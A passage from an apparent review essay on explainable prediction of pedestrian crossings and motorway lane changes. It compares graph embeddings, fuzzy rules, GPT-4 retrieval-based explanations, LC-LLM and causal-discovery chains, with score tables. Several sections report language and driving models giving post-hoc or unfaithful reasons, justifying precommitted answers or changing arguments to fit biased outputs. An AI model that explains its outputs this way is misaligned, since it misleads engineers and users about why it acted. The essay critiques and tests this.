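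The overlap probably didn't inflate the score much. Without rules, only 20 numbers determine every pedestrian forecast, which is too few to encode individual people. The later evaluation, with 136 videos for training and 35 others for testing, gave a higher F1 of 0.87. The conference paper gives no accuracy figures, so its share of crossers can't be calculated, and the rise may reflect another change in that share.

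The two papers also report opposite effects of adding the if–then rules on PSI. F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.79 in the conference paper and rose from 0.81 to 0.84 in the journal version. The 0.79 may be a misprint, because the precision and recall next to it, 0.75 and 0.95, give 0.84. When Melo and colleagues kept only the 13 rules that applied most often, F1 was 0.79 on JAAD and 0.78 on PSI, lower than with no rules (0.81 and 0.84).

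The best evidence for the rules is the drop in false alarms in the newer JAAD results. The share of non-crossing pedestrians wrongly predicted to cross falls from about a half to about a quarter, although F1 rises only from 0.86 to 0.87. A car that brakes for every predicted crossing would therefore stop about half as often for people who don't cross. The test set has only 35 videos, so some of this improvement could be chance.

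### Lane changes, second by second

Pedestrian studies usually average their scores over all pedestrians and all prediction times, as Rasouli and Kotseruba note. The lane-change results are more informative because Hussien and colleagues tested each prediction time separately. They also used the last 12 of the 60 highD recordings only for testing, so that cars heading for the same motorway exit would not appear in both the training and test data. The scores are macro F1, in percent. The last column shows the later predictor with 12 features, which Manzour and colleagues trained on dangerous lane changes as well.

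| Seconds before crossing the marking | Graph, 7 features | Decision tree | Graph, 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 95.5 |
| 2 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| 3 | 93.6 | 91.8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 66.5 | 59.6 | 65.5 |

(The published average for the tree at one second is 98.88, but its three class scores average 97.88.)

The predictor's macro F1 of 93.6 three seconds ahead is a strong result. At four seconds, it predicts only 46% of lane changes to the left and 42% of those to the right, but about nine in ten of the lane changes it forecasts are still correct.

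Two neural networks from other groups scored 95.2 and 91.8 at two seconds, against 98.0 for the graph. Hussien and colleagues count this as a win for their method. But the decision tree, which uses no graph, scored 97.2, so it had most of the same advantage over the networks. That advantage may come from the choice of test cases or the input features.

The networks sometimes score higher. Over the whole four seconds, LC-LLM, a language model that other researchers adapted to this task, averages 97.1, compared with 90.0 for the 12-feature predictor. Most of the difference comes from the fourth second, where LC-LLM scores 93.0 and the 12-feature predictor scores 76.0. If the test cases are comparable, readable categories lower the score much more before a car starts drifting sideways than after.

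A lane-change predictor's precision also depends on the share of lane changes in the data, so it can be much lower on a real motorway than in the test. At each of the four times, the seven-feature predictor correctly recognises 96.96% of lane-keeping cars, so about 3% of them cause a false alarm. Suppose that on a real motorway 1 observation in 100 comes three seconds before a lane change. Out of 10,000 observations, the predictor would catch about 91 of the 100 lane changes and raise about 300 false alarms. Fewer than one in four of its lane-change forecasts would be right, compared with more than 95% in the test. A planner could reduce false alarms by waiting for several such forecasts in a row, but the warning would come later.

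### Fifty dangerous lane changes

highD contains ordinary driving, and a car needs warnings most when somebody swerves. Videos of real crashes exist, but they don't come with speeds and distances. Manzour and colleagues therefore watched such videos and rebuilt similar scenes in the CARLA simulator, which records the position, speed, acceleration, lights and neighbours of every vehicle. The resulting 50 scenes, 25 with a lane change to the left and 25 to the right, make up the CRASH dataset. It also contains the "attraction score" that the later predictor uses, which is a lane's average speed divided by its traffic density.

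They then trained one predictor on highD and CRASH together and another on highD alone, and tested both on the dangerous lane changes.

| Seconds before the lane change | Trained on highD and CRASH | Trained on highD only |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 99.3 | 89.3 |
| 1–2 | 91.9 | 36.1 |
| 2–3 | 91.5 | 30.6 |
| 3–4 | 81.8 | 21.9 |
| Whole period | 91.5 | 50.7 |

I think the right-hand column is more important. A predictor that does very well on ordinary traffic fails to predict emergencies until the last second, when the other car is probably already moving sideways. Such a predictor has to be exposed to dangerous cases before anyone relies on it.

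The score of 91.5 is harder to interpret. Manzour and colleagues don't report how they divided the 50 scenarios between training and testing. If they held back a fifth, as they did with highD, the test covered ten scenarios, and frames from the same scenario are not independent cases. The group also designed all 50 scenarios, so the test scenes may resemble the training scenes more than real emergencies would. Because every scenario ends in a lane change, the score doesn't measure how often the predictor would wrongly predict one when a driver only brakes.

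The group tested whether forecasts help by connecting the predictor to a simulated car. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula based on speed and the gap ahead, controlled the car's acceleration. Without forecasts, the car detected an empty lane, sped up and hit a vehicle that cut in from the right. With forecasts, it slowed down early and avoided the crash. The group also ran the predictor on a video of a real collision, where it forecast the lane change three seconds ahead. These demonstrations used chosen scenes and don't show how often the system succeeds or brakes needlessly.

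The later ride-comfort study by Manzour and colleagues measured the effect in a similar merging scene. In the three seconds before the crash, the car without forecasts reached a deceleration of 6.4 m/s². Early braking reduced the peak by 31.5%, to 4.4 m/s², and changing lanes reduced it by 91.0%, to 0.6 m/s². Passengers would hardly have noticed the benefit of early braking, though, because the ride improved only from 1.52 to 1.42 m/s² on a standard vibration scale, and both values fall where the ranges for "uncomfortable" and "very uncomfortable" overlap. Changing lanes reduced the vibration value to 0.53 m/s², but that car had a three-lane road and the others had two lanes.

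None of these driving tests included another predictor for comparison. A decision tree that gave the same warning at the same moment would have prevented the same crashes.

### A graph or a plain table

The lane-change graph does not connect a vehicle node to the cars around it or to the vehicle's own past. It holds the same information as a table with one row per observation, seven feature columns and one column for the answer. The pedestrian graph does link successive frames, but the forecast never uses those links to look up what the pedestrian did a moment ago.

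The obvious baseline for data like this is naive Bayes, which uses the same formula but gets its probabilities by counting. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 observations of people who crossed, 800 of them near the curb, and 1,000 of people who didn't, 400 of them near the curb. The two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, their ratio is 2, and closeness to the curb contributes +0.69, as in the invented example of the pedestrian at the curb. Adding 1 to every count keeps a rare value from getting a probability of zero.

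Hussien and colleagues compared their predictors with decision trees and fuzzy rules but not with naive Bayes, which would have been the most informative comparison because it keeps everything except the embedding. Because naive Bayes relies on counting, it also avoids several problems that the embedding creates. Its numbers are conditional probabilities of the training data and need no conversion from scores, and an engineer can look up the 1,200 observations behind the +0.69. It also requires no choice of embedding model, which for lane changes meant the difference between 12% with ComplEx and 93.6% with TransE.

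Naive Bayes would still count overlapping facts twice. Logistic regression, another standard method, can correct for that by fitting all the terms together. For the pedestrian predictor without rules, it would find the 20 numbers that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The embedding's forecasts always reduce to 20 such numbers too, so the embedding cannot fit the training data better by that measure. It could still do better on new pedestrians, but with thousands of observations and only 20 numbers to set, there isn't much room for improvement.

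The graph's lead over the decision tree at four seconds, 66.5 to 59.6, can be explained more simply than by the embedding. Each fact is only weakly predictive four seconds ahead. A tree divides the data into smaller and smaller groups and soon runs out of cases, while a formula that adds up one term per fact can use every fact at once. Naive Bayes, which has no embedding, adds them up in the same way.

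*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026), from outside the group, comes closest to the missing test. It applied Bayes' rule to highD without a graph or categories. For each manoeuvre, it fitted a mixture of bell curves to four measurements, the car's forward and sideways speed and acceleration, and it updated the probabilities over the last 0.4 seconds of frames. For predicting whether a car would change lane within the next four seconds, this small model had a macro F1 of 91.2, compared with 94.6 for boosted decision trees that used 16 measurements, including gaps and relative speeds to six neighbours.

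Those scores are in the same range as the 90.0 that the 12-feature graph predictor averages over four seconds, which makes it hard to argue that forecasts of this quality require a graph. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because the test cases differ and the mixtures, unlike naive Bayes, can represent measurements that depend on each other. Kılınç and colleagues also trained the mixture model in under two seconds on a laptop and checked its probabilities against what drivers did, which the Alcalá group has not reported doing.

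A graph could help by representing facts that don't fit into a fixed set of columns. The pedestrian at the curb may be alone or with four friends, one of whom has already stepped into the road. A car may be closing on another that is about to brake for a third. A graph can record such facts by adding links, whereas a table needs a new column for each possibility. The Alcalá ontologies have no relation between one pedestrian and another, and they describe a neighbouring car only by the risk it poses to the target. If the group added such links, it could test their value by comparing scores with and without them.

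The embedding may also cope better with scarce data, by using what it has learned about common values to place rare ones. That would be easy to check by training the graph predictor and naive Bayes on ever smaller parts of JAAD. The graph is useful for storing and querying scenes whichever method makes the forecast. An engineer could replace each of the embedding's 17 scores with a count without changing any triples or queries.

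## Explanations as rules and as written sentences

Few people would want an explanation made of 17 scores, so Hussien and colleagues offer two kinds that are easier to read: if–then rules that fit the pedestrian, and a short paragraph in which GPT-4 gives reasons for the forecast. The rules are loosely connected to the calculation behind the forecast, and the paragraph is even more loosely connected to it.

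### Fuzzy sets and weighted rules

Fuzzy logic avoids sharp cut-offs between categories by letting a statement be partly true. A fuzzy set's membership function assigns each measurement a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Suppose membership in "near the car" falls steadily from 1 at 10 metres to 0 at 20 metres, while membership in "middle distance" rises from 0 to 1 over the same range. A pedestrian at 14 metres then belongs to "near the car" with degree 0.6 and to "middle distance" with degree 0.4.

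For body direction, the right-facing quarter runs from 315° through 0° to 45°, so it is split between the two ends of the scale. Melo Castillo and colleagues first add 45° to every angle so that each direction covers one continuous range.

A fuzzy rule links one or more of these statements to an outcome and a weight. An invented example is "if the pedestrian is near the curb and near the car, then they cross, weight 0.8". The weight measures how reliably the conditions occur with the outcome in the training data. It is not a probability of crossing, so a rule for crossing with a weight of 0.48 still counts in favour of crossing.

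Melo and colleagues generated the rules with an algorithm called IVTURS-FARC, which searched the recorded features for combinations that tend to occur with one outcome. It found 51 rules in JAAD and 60 in PSI.

### Forecasting with rules alone

The 2025 predictor by Melo Castillo and colleagues uses fuzzy rules without a graph or an embedding. Its inputs are the usual five features and whether a zebra crossing is present. It uses Takagi–Sugeno inference, which calculates how strongly each rule's conditions hold and then averages the rules' outcomes, weighted by that strength. Crossing counts as 1 and not crossing as 0, and the predictor outputs "cross" if the average is above 0.5.

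Suppose only two rules apply to a pedestrian who is near the curb, not looking, and 14 metres from the car. The numbers are again invented, and a rule with two conditions holds only as strongly as its weaker condition.

| Rule | Strength | Weight | Strength × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the curb and near the car: cross | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Not looking and at a middle distance from the car: not cross | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

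The result is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.24) = 0.67, so the forecast is "cross". At 17 metres the strengths would be 0.3 and 0.7, the result would be 0.36, and the forecast would change. An activated rule is a faithful explanation here because the forecast is computed only from activated rules. An engineer can delete a rule and recompute the result.

The difficulty is that there are many rules and they depend heavily on the training videos. Each row below is a different set of rules, tested on both datasets.

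| Training data | Rules | JAAD accuracy | JAAD F1 | PIE accuracy | PIE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 rows from JAAD, random videos, best of three draws | 70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 8,000 rows from JAAD, random videos, worst of three draws | 66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 80,000 rows from PIE | 36 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 rows from each | 64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

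Choosing different JAAD videos at random changed the F1 on JAAD by 11 points, so a rule may depend on which videos were chosen and not hold for pedestrians in general. Rules from PIE did poorly on JAAD despite ten times as much training data. The group concedes that the method doesn't significantly improve accuracy or F1 over earlier predictors, and presents explainability as its main advantage. On PIE, a neural network called SingleRNN had an F1 of 0.67 in the group's comparison.

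Removing one feature at a time shows which features the rules depend on. For a predictor trained on 14,000 rows, removing closeness to the road lowered the F1 score on JAAD from 0.75 to 0.34, while removing gaze raised it slightly, to 0.77. An explanation from these rules that emphasizes where the pedestrian was looking would therefore probably exaggerate the importance of gaze. The rules about body direction also contradict one another, as one would expect when "left" can mean towards the road or away from it.

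Several of the 64 rules may apply to the same pedestrian, and on PIE even the most frequent rule was active only 7.34% of the time. Each rule is easy to read, but the whole list is harder to understand than the 20 numbers that determine the graph predictor's forecasts when it uses no rules.

### Rules as nodes in the graph

Melo and colleagues add each rule to the graph as two nodes. One holds the conditions, such as Left_NearFromCurb_Walk, and the other holds the outcome and weight, such as cross-0.73. The relation RULE links a pedestrian in a given frame to the conditions node of every rule that matches. INTENTION links the conditions node to the outcome node, and ACTION links the outcome node to crossRoad or noCrossRoad.

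The conversion discards most of what made the rules fuzzy. The pedestrian's features are already categories by this stage, so a rule either matches or doesn't. The weight becomes part of a name, such as cross-0.73. The embedding assigns that name a vector as it would any other label, without using the fact that 0.73 is greater than 0.48.

An activated rule in this system means that the pedestrian meets the rule's conditions and that such pedestrians tended to behave in a certain way in the training data. It doesn't show how much the rule changed the forecast. The Bayesian calculation uses the embedding's score for the rule, which may not agree with the rule's own outcome. For example, a rule for crossing could in principle score higher with noCrossRoad.

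In the JAAD clip where GPT-4 left out closeness to the road, the two activated rules were "near the road" and "facing left and running". The first has a single condition, so it only restates that the pedestrian was near the road. To find out whether either rule produced the forecast, an engineer would need that rule's scores for both outcomes and a second forecast made without it. Listing any activated rules for the opposite outcome would also help, because a reader who sees only the rules that agree with a forecast cannot tell an easy case from a close one.

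When Melo and colleagues cut the rules to the 13 most frequently activated, F1 fell, and they concluded that the full set is important. But on PSI, precision improved from 0.75 to 0.79, while recall fell from 0.95 to 0.77. If about 75% of the pedestrians crossed, as in the group's later PSI tests, the full set wrongly predicted crossing for about 95% of those who didn't cross, and the 13 rules for about 60%. The full set had the higher F1 because it predicted crossing for nearly everyone. On JAAD, precision stayed at 0.79 and recall fell only from 0.84 to 0.80.

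Frequency was also a poor way to choose the rules. A rule that applies to almost every pedestrian can't help separate those who cross from those who don't, but a rare rule may be enough to predict what the few pedestrians it covers will do.

### How GPT-4 gets its material

The written explanations come from a separate program that runs after the forecast. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in four steps:

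1. The software writes a query that contains the road user's categories and the predicted outcome.
2. A text-embedding model, unrelated to the graph's embedding, turns the query into a vector.
3. The software fetches the stored training records whose vectors are closest.
4. GPT-4 receives the query, the records and some instructions, and writes the justification.

For lane changes, each stored record is the set of triples for one training sample, and the instructions tell GPT-4 to use the most similar one. For pedestrians, the records are sentences that a program generated from the features and labels. One states that a pedestrian will not cross "because" they are looking, facing left, running and at a moderate distance from the road, and because the car is too far away.

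That "because" comes from the template. The program lists every feature as a reason, whatever the outcome. If two people in the training data had the same five features and only one crossed, the document would contain the same reasons for crossing and for not crossing. GPT-4 would probably receive only one of these two records, since the query includes the outcome and so tends to match records with the same outcome.

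The explanation would be more informative if the query left out the outcome, fetched every record with the same five facts and counted how many of those pedestrians crossed. A reader could check a claim like "Of 26 similar pedestrians, 19 crossed", and it would show how uncertain the case was.

The instructions make the uncertainty even harder to see by allowing at most three sentences about a pedestrian and forbidding conditional words such as "may". GPT-4 doesn't receive the probabilities either, so it has no basis for describing a forecast of 0.51 differently from one of 0.99. The instructions let it answer that it doesn't know, but it has little occasion to do so when the query states the outcome and asks why.

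### Reasons that don't follow

Hussien and colleagues print GPT-4's explanations for two moments in the overtaking scene. At the first, the forecast is that the car will keep its lane. GPT-4 sensibly gives the high risk from the car behind on the left as a reason against moving left. It adds that the medium risk ahead makes a right lane change less attractive.

This doesn't follow. The car ahead is in the target car's own lane, so it is a reason to leave that lane in either direction. The categories also don't support GPT-4's conclusion that staying put is the safest option, because the right lane has only low risks. A better reason might be that German law generally forbids overtaking on the right, but the graph contains no traffic rules. Two seconds later the forecast is a left lane change, and GPT-4 gives the same medium risk ahead as the reason for it. The second explanation mentions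 the low risk from behind on the left but doesn't point out that this is what had changed.

In the pedestrian examples, GPT-4 adds states of mind. For the person who is running and facing left, its explanation includes urgency or confidence and a judgement that the car is far enough away. None of this is in the five facts, and people can run into the road without judging the distance. GPT-4 also interprets "facing left" as looking towards oncoming traffic, although the graph doesn't record where traffic is coming from.

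In a second clip, the forecast is that the pedestrian won't cross. GPT-4 writes that they aren't looking at the car or the road and seem to be continuing along the pavement. This is a plausible reading of the video, but the graph has no node for a pavement, and its only information about gaze is whether someone is looking at the car.

Hussien and colleagues call the lane-change explanations "clear, reasonable, and precise". They report no ratings by other people and no comparison with the scores.

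### The case for retrieval, and a test of it

Manzour and colleagues defend the method by arguing that a language model's own knowledge is hard to verify, while retrieval ties its reasons to records outside the model that a person can check. This is an advantage if the explanation identifies the records it draws on, so that an engineer can look them up. The published explanations don't identify their records, and GPT-4 still adds material of its own, such as the pavement and the confident runner.

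A more serious problem is that the records show what other road users did, while the forecast came from the scores. Manzour and colleagues also argue that their Bayesian calculation lets a user trace each input's effect on the forecast. This argument is stronger, but it applies to a calculation that GPT-4 is never given.

GPT-4 therefore starts from an answer and generates reasons for it, even when the answer is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies this kind of backward reasoning and warns of explanations that "merely justify precommitted answers".

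One could test this by swapping the predicted outcome for the pedestrian at the curb. An engineer would keep the five facts fixed and run the whole RAG program twice, once with "will cross" and once with "will not cross". The first explanation might be that the person will cross because they are walking, close to the road and unaware of the car. The second might be that the person won't cross because they aren't checking for traffic and are just walking along the pavement, which is close to what GPT-4 wrote about the clip above.

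Readers would then see the facts and both explanations, and guess which forecast the predictor had made. A second group would guess from the facts alone. If the first group did no better than the second, they would have learned nothing about the forecast from the explanations. The engineer should also reword the query without changing its meaning, to see how much the text varies with wording alone, and should include forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Neither Hussien and colleagues nor Manzour and colleagues report such a test.

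The swap would show whether the text can alert a reader to a bad forecast. To learn whether the facts it names affected the forecast, researchers would also need to change those facts and recompute the forecast.

### LC-LLM: one model for the forecast and the reasons

Alternatively, the model that makes the forecast can also generate the explanation. In *LC-LLM*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) adapted Llama 2, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to predict lane changes on highD. The model takes a description of the scene in words and numbers, including the car's path over the past two seconds and the nearest vehicles in eight directions. It outputs a list of "notable features", a "potential behaviour", the predicted manoeuvre and a path for the next four seconds.

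LC-LLM writes its reasons before its forecast, so they can influence it, whereas GPT-4 writes its paragraph after the Alcalá forecast is complete. Adding the written reasoning to the training improved LC-LLM's predicted paths. However, the potential behaviour in that reasoning already contains the answer, so a forecast of a left lane change only repeats what the model wrote in "Change to the left lane for overtaking".

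The reasons LC-LLM learned from are also less informative than they look, because a program wrote them using fixed thresholds and the recorded outcome. For example, the program counted a sideways speed above 1.5 km/h as notable, and also a truck within 100 metres ahead. If a car in the middle or right-hand lane was behind a slower vehicle and then moved left, the program recorded the purpose as overtaking. Some of those drivers may have been making room for someone joining the motorway, but the model was trained to give "overtaking" as their reason too.

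Peng and colleagues report an interpretability score of 97.2 out of 100. They compared the model's reasoning with the program's labels in 100 cases, deducting 10 points for each wrong, missing or extra feature and 50 for a wrong behaviour. The average loss of 2.8 points means that at most five of the 100 behaviours were wrong, so the model reproduces the labels very well. The score doesn't measure whether the written reasons affect the forecast, so it could be equally high if they had no effect.

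LC-LLM is also slow. It took 26.7 seconds to process a batch of 32 cases, compared with about a hundredth of a second for two smaller neural networks. The Alcalá design has a practical advantage because the car can act on a forecast while GPT-4 is still generating text.

### Do driving models follow their written reasons?

To test a model like LC-LLM, one can rewrite its reasons and see whether the forecast changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), using four models that take in camera images, write reasoning and then plan the car's own path. They deleted the reasoning, rewrote the decision with another language model, negated it, or replaced it with a decision from a different scene. They measured how far the planned path moved, subtracted the movement caused by a harmless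 paraphrase, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

The table gives results for three of the models on the same driving scenes. An effect of 100% would be as large as the effect of blanking the cameras. The last column covers unedited reasoning that mentions a move to the left or right.

| Model | Deleted | Rewritten | Negated | Swapped | Path ended on the stated side |
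|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 1% | 4% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 3% | 2% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 18% | 14% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text and actions nearly always agree, but changing the meaning of the text has little effect on the path. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a model's actions depend on its stated reasons. The text and the path can agree without the path depending on the text if both come from the same visual features, as in some designs described in the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026). AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could influence both in the same way.

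Alpamayo-1.5 responds much more to changes in meaning, but its path ended on the stated side in fewer than half of the cases. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because Manalu and colleagues judged the side by where the path ended, and a car that shifts slightly left on a right-hand bend could be counted as a mismatch. But the typical end points of "left" and "right" paths differed by only one centimetre, which is hard to explain if the words describe the manoeuvre.

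The group also edited the images to erase objects that the models had given as reasons. These objects no longer appeared in the new reasoning, but the new path did not always match that reasoning.

Training can raise a model's performance without making its reasons better. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish "functional" reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. On 200 scenes, they compared an Alpamayo model before and after further training on its driving. The planned paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. LC-LLM's gain from written reasoning is likewise evidence that the reasoning is functional, but it does not show whether the reasoning is faithful.

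Foutter and colleagues then trained a model to write reasons that match the scene, follow from one another and fit the action. Its consistency score was 4% higher than with training that rewarded only agreement between the reasons and the action. It also responded to artificial images of rare situations 1.6 times as much as a leading model did. They point out, however, that a model can write perfectly consistent reasons and still compute its path in some other way.

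*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a wider comparison, asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly and four did worse than chance. The comparison also found no link across models between correct answers and more accurate paths, though with so few models it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

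General-purpose language models have the same weakness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 models on pairs of questions and found that some change their arguments to fit an answer they are already biased towards. One model, for example, used different reasoning for each question in a pair, which let it answer "no" to both. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then explained their reasoning after they were told the answer. DeepSeek V4's explanations were by far the most likely to mention stereotypes. Without labels, it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence, so a model's fluent explanation of a mistake is poor evidence that it can avoid that mistake.

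### Giving the writer the calculation

The Alcalá predictor has an advantage over all these models because its calculation is available. The software could calculate each fact's contribution from the scores and pass it to GPT-4 with the probability. In the invented example of the pedestrian at the curb, the explanation might then read: "This person is forecast to cross, with a probability of 0.75. Being near the curb counted most, followed by walking. Not looking at the car counted slightly against." A simple template could produce those sentences without a language model, and an engineer could check each one against the scores.

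*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for question-answering models, between reasons that a model writes for its own answers and text written from calculated contributions. A driving version could give engineers one of the two kinds of explanation, change a fact about the pedestrian and ask them to predict the new forecast. Engineers who had read the text above should expect the forecast to stay at "cross" if the pedestrian looked at the car, while those who had read that the pedestrian will cross because they haven't noticed the car would probably expect it to change.

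## Explanations as chains of causes

A list of contributions might include the gap, the relative speed and the time to collision (TTC) as three reasons for a lane change, when a driver would say only that the car ahead is too slow. To connect such facts, Manzour and colleagues in the Alcalá group proposed a framework in June 2026 that forecasts a lane change and then traces a chain back from it, for instance to a short TTC and from there to a high closing speed. The chain is easier to follow than a list, but it is also a stronger claim, because each link is supposed to be a cause.

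### Predicting a lane change and causing one

Here, a fact is a cause of a manoeuvre if changing the fact would change how often drivers make the manoeuvre. A slow car ahead is a cause of overtaking, because if it sped up, some drivers who would have overtaken it would stay in their lane. A flashing left indicator is an excellent predictor of a left lane change but not a cause of it, because an electrical fault that switched the indicator on would not make the driver move left. *FADO* (2026) makes the same distinction for tables of data. Predictive scores show which columns a model uses, and causal scores show which columns to change in order to get a different outcome.

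A causal graph also differs from a knowledge graph, which holds facts about particular things, such as vehicle 741. The nodes of a causal graph are variables, and an arrow from gap to TTC means that TTC depends on the gap. The same causal graph applies to every car, with different values for each. The new framework keeps the linguistic categories but uses neither a knowledge graph nor an embedding. In it, Manzour and colleagues drop their earlier assumption that related inputs are independent.

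### Interventions, mediators and confounders

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the usual formal definition, in which a constant replaces the function that produces the variable and all the other functions stay the same. P(left | TTC = critical) is the share of left changes among cars that happen to have a critical TTC, whereas P(left | do(TTC = critical)) is what the share would be if something gave every car a critical TTC.

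The two can differ because of a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Traffic density could be one. In this invented example, dense traffic makes both a critical TTC and a left change more common:

| Traffic | Cars with critical TTC | Of these, change left | Other cars | Of these, change left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40 | 20 (50%) | 60 | 18 (30%) |
| Light | 10 | 3 (30%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
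| All | 50 | 23 (46%) | 150 | 27 (18%) |

Across all the cars, left lane changes are 28 percentage points more common when the TTC is critical. At either density the difference is only 20 points, which is the effect of TTC if density is the only confounder. Comparing cars at the same density is called adjusting for density.

A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. If a high closing speed makes drivers change lane by shortening the TTC, then TTC is a mediator between relative speed and the manoeuvre. Adjusting for TTC would remove the effect the analyst wants to measure. In a simulation in *DoWhy* (Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2021), this mistake reduced the estimate of a large effect to zero, with a narrow margin of error, and nothing in the data revealed the mistake. An analyst therefore has to know the direction of the causal arrows before choosing what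 to adjust for.

### Learning the arrows

Manzour and colleagues describe each highD frame with 47 categorical variables. These cover the car's own motion, its lane, the speed limit, rush hour, traffic density, and the gap, relative speed and time to collision (TTC) for the surrounding cars. TTC is divided into categories at −10, 0, 4 and 15 seconds, and negative values mean that two cars are moving apart. They trained their model on 450,000 frames and tested it on 150,000 from other recordings, with equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and cars staying in lane.

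With the manoeuvre as a 48th variable, there are 2,256 possible arrows. An expert matrix forbids those that make no physical sense, but it never forces an arrow into the graph. The manoeuvre lies in the future, so it can't cause anything in the present frame. TTC can't cause the gap, and traffic density can't cause rush hour. The group also consulted a language model on some directions but made the final decisions itself.

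A program called DECI then chooses among the remaining arrows. It treats each variable as a function of the variables that point to it, plus unexplained variation. Neural networks represent the functions, and the training penalises loops and unnecessary arrows. In the learned graph, rush hour points to density, which points to the gap, the speeds of the car and the car ahead, and the manoeuvre. The two speeds point to relative speed. Relative speed and the gap both point to TTC.

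Manzour and colleagues take it as a good sign that these arrows are physically plausible. This is weak evidence, because the matrix had already ruled out some implausible directions. For example, the manoeuvre has no outgoing arrows because the matrix didn't allow any.

DECI's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this case either, because all 48 variables here are discrete. In *Deep End-to-end Causal Inference*, Geffner, Antoran and colleagues (2022) prove that with unlimited data DECI finds the true graph if there are no hidden confounders and some other conditions hold, but they say they can't guarantee this for discrete variables. DECI still did reasonably well in their own tests with discrete data. But a wrong graph can make its estimates of effects much less accurate. On one simulated dataset that they designed to be difficult, DECI's typical error in estimating an effect was about 2.0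 when it had to learn the graph, and 0.4 to 0.5 when they supplied the true one.

It would be better to test a learned graph on traffic where the causal links are already known. Howard and Kunze (2023) did this for ten other methods in *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*. In each scene, a lead car speeds up or slows down, the car behind responds, and a third car neither affects nor responds to them. The correct graph has a single arrow, from the lead car to its follower. Some methods had an F1 close to 1 on simulated scenes, but the best score on real recordings, which included 3,395 scenes from highD, was about 0.565. Howard and Kunze attribute the lower scores to drivers' varying reaction times and the small number of interactions in a short scene. DECI may have done better in the Alcalá study because it had far more data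 to learn from, but the group reports no test of this kind.

### A chain worked through

To explain a forecast, the software starts at the manoeuvre and looks at its parents. For each one it calculates a "lift":

lift = P(child's state | do(parent's state)) − P(child's state)

Manzour and colleagues illustrate this with made-up probabilities for a car that is closing fast on the one ahead. The forecast is that the car will move into the left lane.

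| Link | Before | After setting the parent | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical TTC → left change | 0.24 | 0.43 | +0.19 |
| Much faster than the car ahead → critical TTC | 0.18 | 0.62 | +0.44 |

The resulting explanation is that the car is much faster than the one ahead, so the TTC is critical, and a critical TTC favours a left change. To explain why the car won't move right, the software looks for states that lower the probability of a right change. In the example, being in the rightmost lane lowers that probability from 0.28 to 0.08, a lift of −0.20. This answers the question well, although one would expect a probability nearer zero when there is no lane on the right.

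The lifts in a chain can mislead readers about how much its first link matters. Suppose relative speed affects the manoeuvre only through TTC, and there are no confounders. If the overall probability of a left change is 0.24, the probability when the TTC isn't critical must be about 0.20. Setting the relative speed to "much faster" then gives 0.62 × 0.43 + 0.38 × 0.20, or about 0.34. The fast approach therefore adds 0.10 to the probability of a left change, which is less than the lift of either link (0.44 and 0.19). An explanation would be clearer if it included this total.

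The group also shows chains for real recordings. In one, the model first forecasts a left lane change 7.16 seconds before the car reaches the lane marking. Five seconds before the marking, it gives the left change a probability of 95%. The chain runs from the speed limit to the car's high speed, then to its relative speed, its TTC and the left change. In another recording, the model first forecasts a right lane change 4.52 seconds ahead. One branch of its explanation starts with the speed of the car ahead on the right, and another starts with the speed of the car behind. The lane position counts against a left change.

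### Measured effects and scores

Manzour and colleagues estimated how much various interventions would change the probability of a lane change to the left or right. They used a software library, also called DoWhy, for three "refutation" tests. The first replaces the supposed cause with random values, so the estimated effect should vanish. The second adds a random variable to the adjustment and the third uses only 80% of the data, and neither should change the estimate much.

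| Intervention | Effect | Random cause | Random variable added | 80% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways speed, from centred to moving right | +0.498 | −0.001 | +0.501 | +0.505 |
| Sideways acceleration, from neutral to strong right | +0.488 | −0.002 | +0.482 | +0.486 |
| TTC with the car ahead, from diverging fast to critical | +0.451 | +0.002 | +0.455 | +0.445 |
| Speed relative to the car alongside on the right, from much faster to similar | −0.452 | −0.001 | −0.458 | −0.455 |
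| Speed relative to the car ahead, from similar to much faster | +0.379 | 0.000 | +0.377 | +0.370 |

All five effects pass, but the two largest positive ones are hardly causes of a lane change. A car that is moving to the right has usually begun its lane change, so sideways speed is more like the first part of the manoeuvre than a reason for it.

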